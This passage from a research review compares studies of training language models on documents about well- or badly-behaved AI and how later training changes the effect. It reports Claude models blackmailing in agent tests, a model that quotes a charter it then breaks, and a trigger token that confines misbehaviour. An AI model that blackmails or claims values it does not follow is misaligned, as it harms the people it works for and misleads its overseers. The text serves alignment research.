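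The copies trained on either kind of document had chat scores at least as good as those of the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whether the AI systems in them behaved well or badly. That would also fit the puzzling result from Tice and colleagues, in which bad examples led to better behavior after post-training.

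Claude's blackmail may have been a side effect of training for other abilities. In the experiment, reinforcement learning without any safety data improved behavior on every chat test except blackmail. Such training evidently doesn't have to make a model worse in general, but it can leave the blackmail in place.

### Why the studies disagree

The amount of text doesn't explain the disagreement, since OpenAI and Anthropic used similar amounts and Tice and colleagues got strong effects from 500 million tokens. The studies differ more in what the documents described and what training came afterward.

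| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini | Haiku-class and Sonnet-class Claude models |
| Documents | AI systems in situations like those in the test | Part of the same collection | Claude's constitution, and stories about Claude and other AI |
| Later training | Chat examples and preference pairs, including safety | Reasoning, without safety | Chat examples, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness |
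| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests | Agent scenarios, questions about the constitution and a broader assessment |
| Effect of good examples | Large | Small on the questions, inconsistent elsewhere | Large |

Blackmail is the only scenario that both companies tested, and their results on it largely agree. OpenAI's copy trained on good examples behaved better than the other two. OpenAI's documents may have been too unlike the situations in its other tests. Anthropic's documents also described the character that later training would teach the model to play, whereas OpenAI's described miscellaneous fictional AI systems. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the behavior that its documents had encouraged, while OpenAI's was not designed to do so. No study has varied these factors one at a time across the two companies' methods.

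In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined the role of later training in an invented world where the model assigns crews to trading ships. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a charter that requires fair assignments. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. In a test where the right crew was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

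They repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the cheapest crew won against the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed it in conversation about as readily as before. A prior from documents can therefore determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples, but a few clear examples can override it. A model's statements about its values are also a poor guide to which influence will prevail.

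The later training method also mattered. In a model from the Gemma 4 family, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This fits OpenAI's finding that the effects tended to fade after reasoning training, though one artificial task can't show that the cause was the same.

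A prior should matter most where later training gives no guidance, but even there the effect varied. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Documents about the charter raised compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The gains were smaller when the documents described these clauses without showing an AI applying them.

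Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) supports Anthropic's finding about advice. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on similar conversations, and it improved on all four safety tests that differed substantially from the training data, including one in which a simulated client tried to get a therapist to endorse delusions. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts. The early models could list the desired traits but didn't reliably display them, like the Gemma model that quoted the charter but didn't follow it.

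### Testing the prior with degenerate inputs

These studies all tested models on coherent questions, conversations and tasks rather than degenerate inputs, so they don't show whether better documents would improve what a model writes after hundreds of repetitions or without its chat format.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, where they tried to confine bad behavior to one context. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only when a special new token is present. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with this token in the prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not trained on the documents. However, prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompts brought back some of the bad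 behavior even without the token, and the method did not work reliably in either a smaller or a larger model of the same family.

A direct test could use two of the models that Tice and colleagues have published, one pretrained on ordinary web text and the other given accounts of well-behaved AI, both after post-training. Researchers would remove the chat format or put a long repetition before each question, then compare the probabilities of the two answers. The repetition should come first because a model loses track of text that precedes it. The table shows the results expected on the article questions under different kinds of failure.

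| What the input does | Misaligned choices, ordinary pretraining | Misaligned choices, accounts of well-behaved AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 13% |
| Returns each model to its own base | 45% | 9% |
| Removes caution in general | Above 35% | Above 13% |
| Makes the choice random | 50% | 50% |

Only a return to base model behavior would make one model worse and the other better. The fall from 13% to 9% is about twice its standard error, so the test would need more variations of each question than the original study used. The base-model figures also come from prompts with slightly different wording, so researchers would have to give the base models the same degenerate inputs. Those inputs might change the base models' answers too.

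Researchers should also have the models write freely about an AI in a difficult situation, because two models can choose the same answer for different reasons. They could compute the KL divergence of each post-trained model from its own base model on that text. If the divergence fell sharply and the stories differed as the models' pretraining data would suggest, that would be good evidence that the input had returned the models to their pretraining prior.
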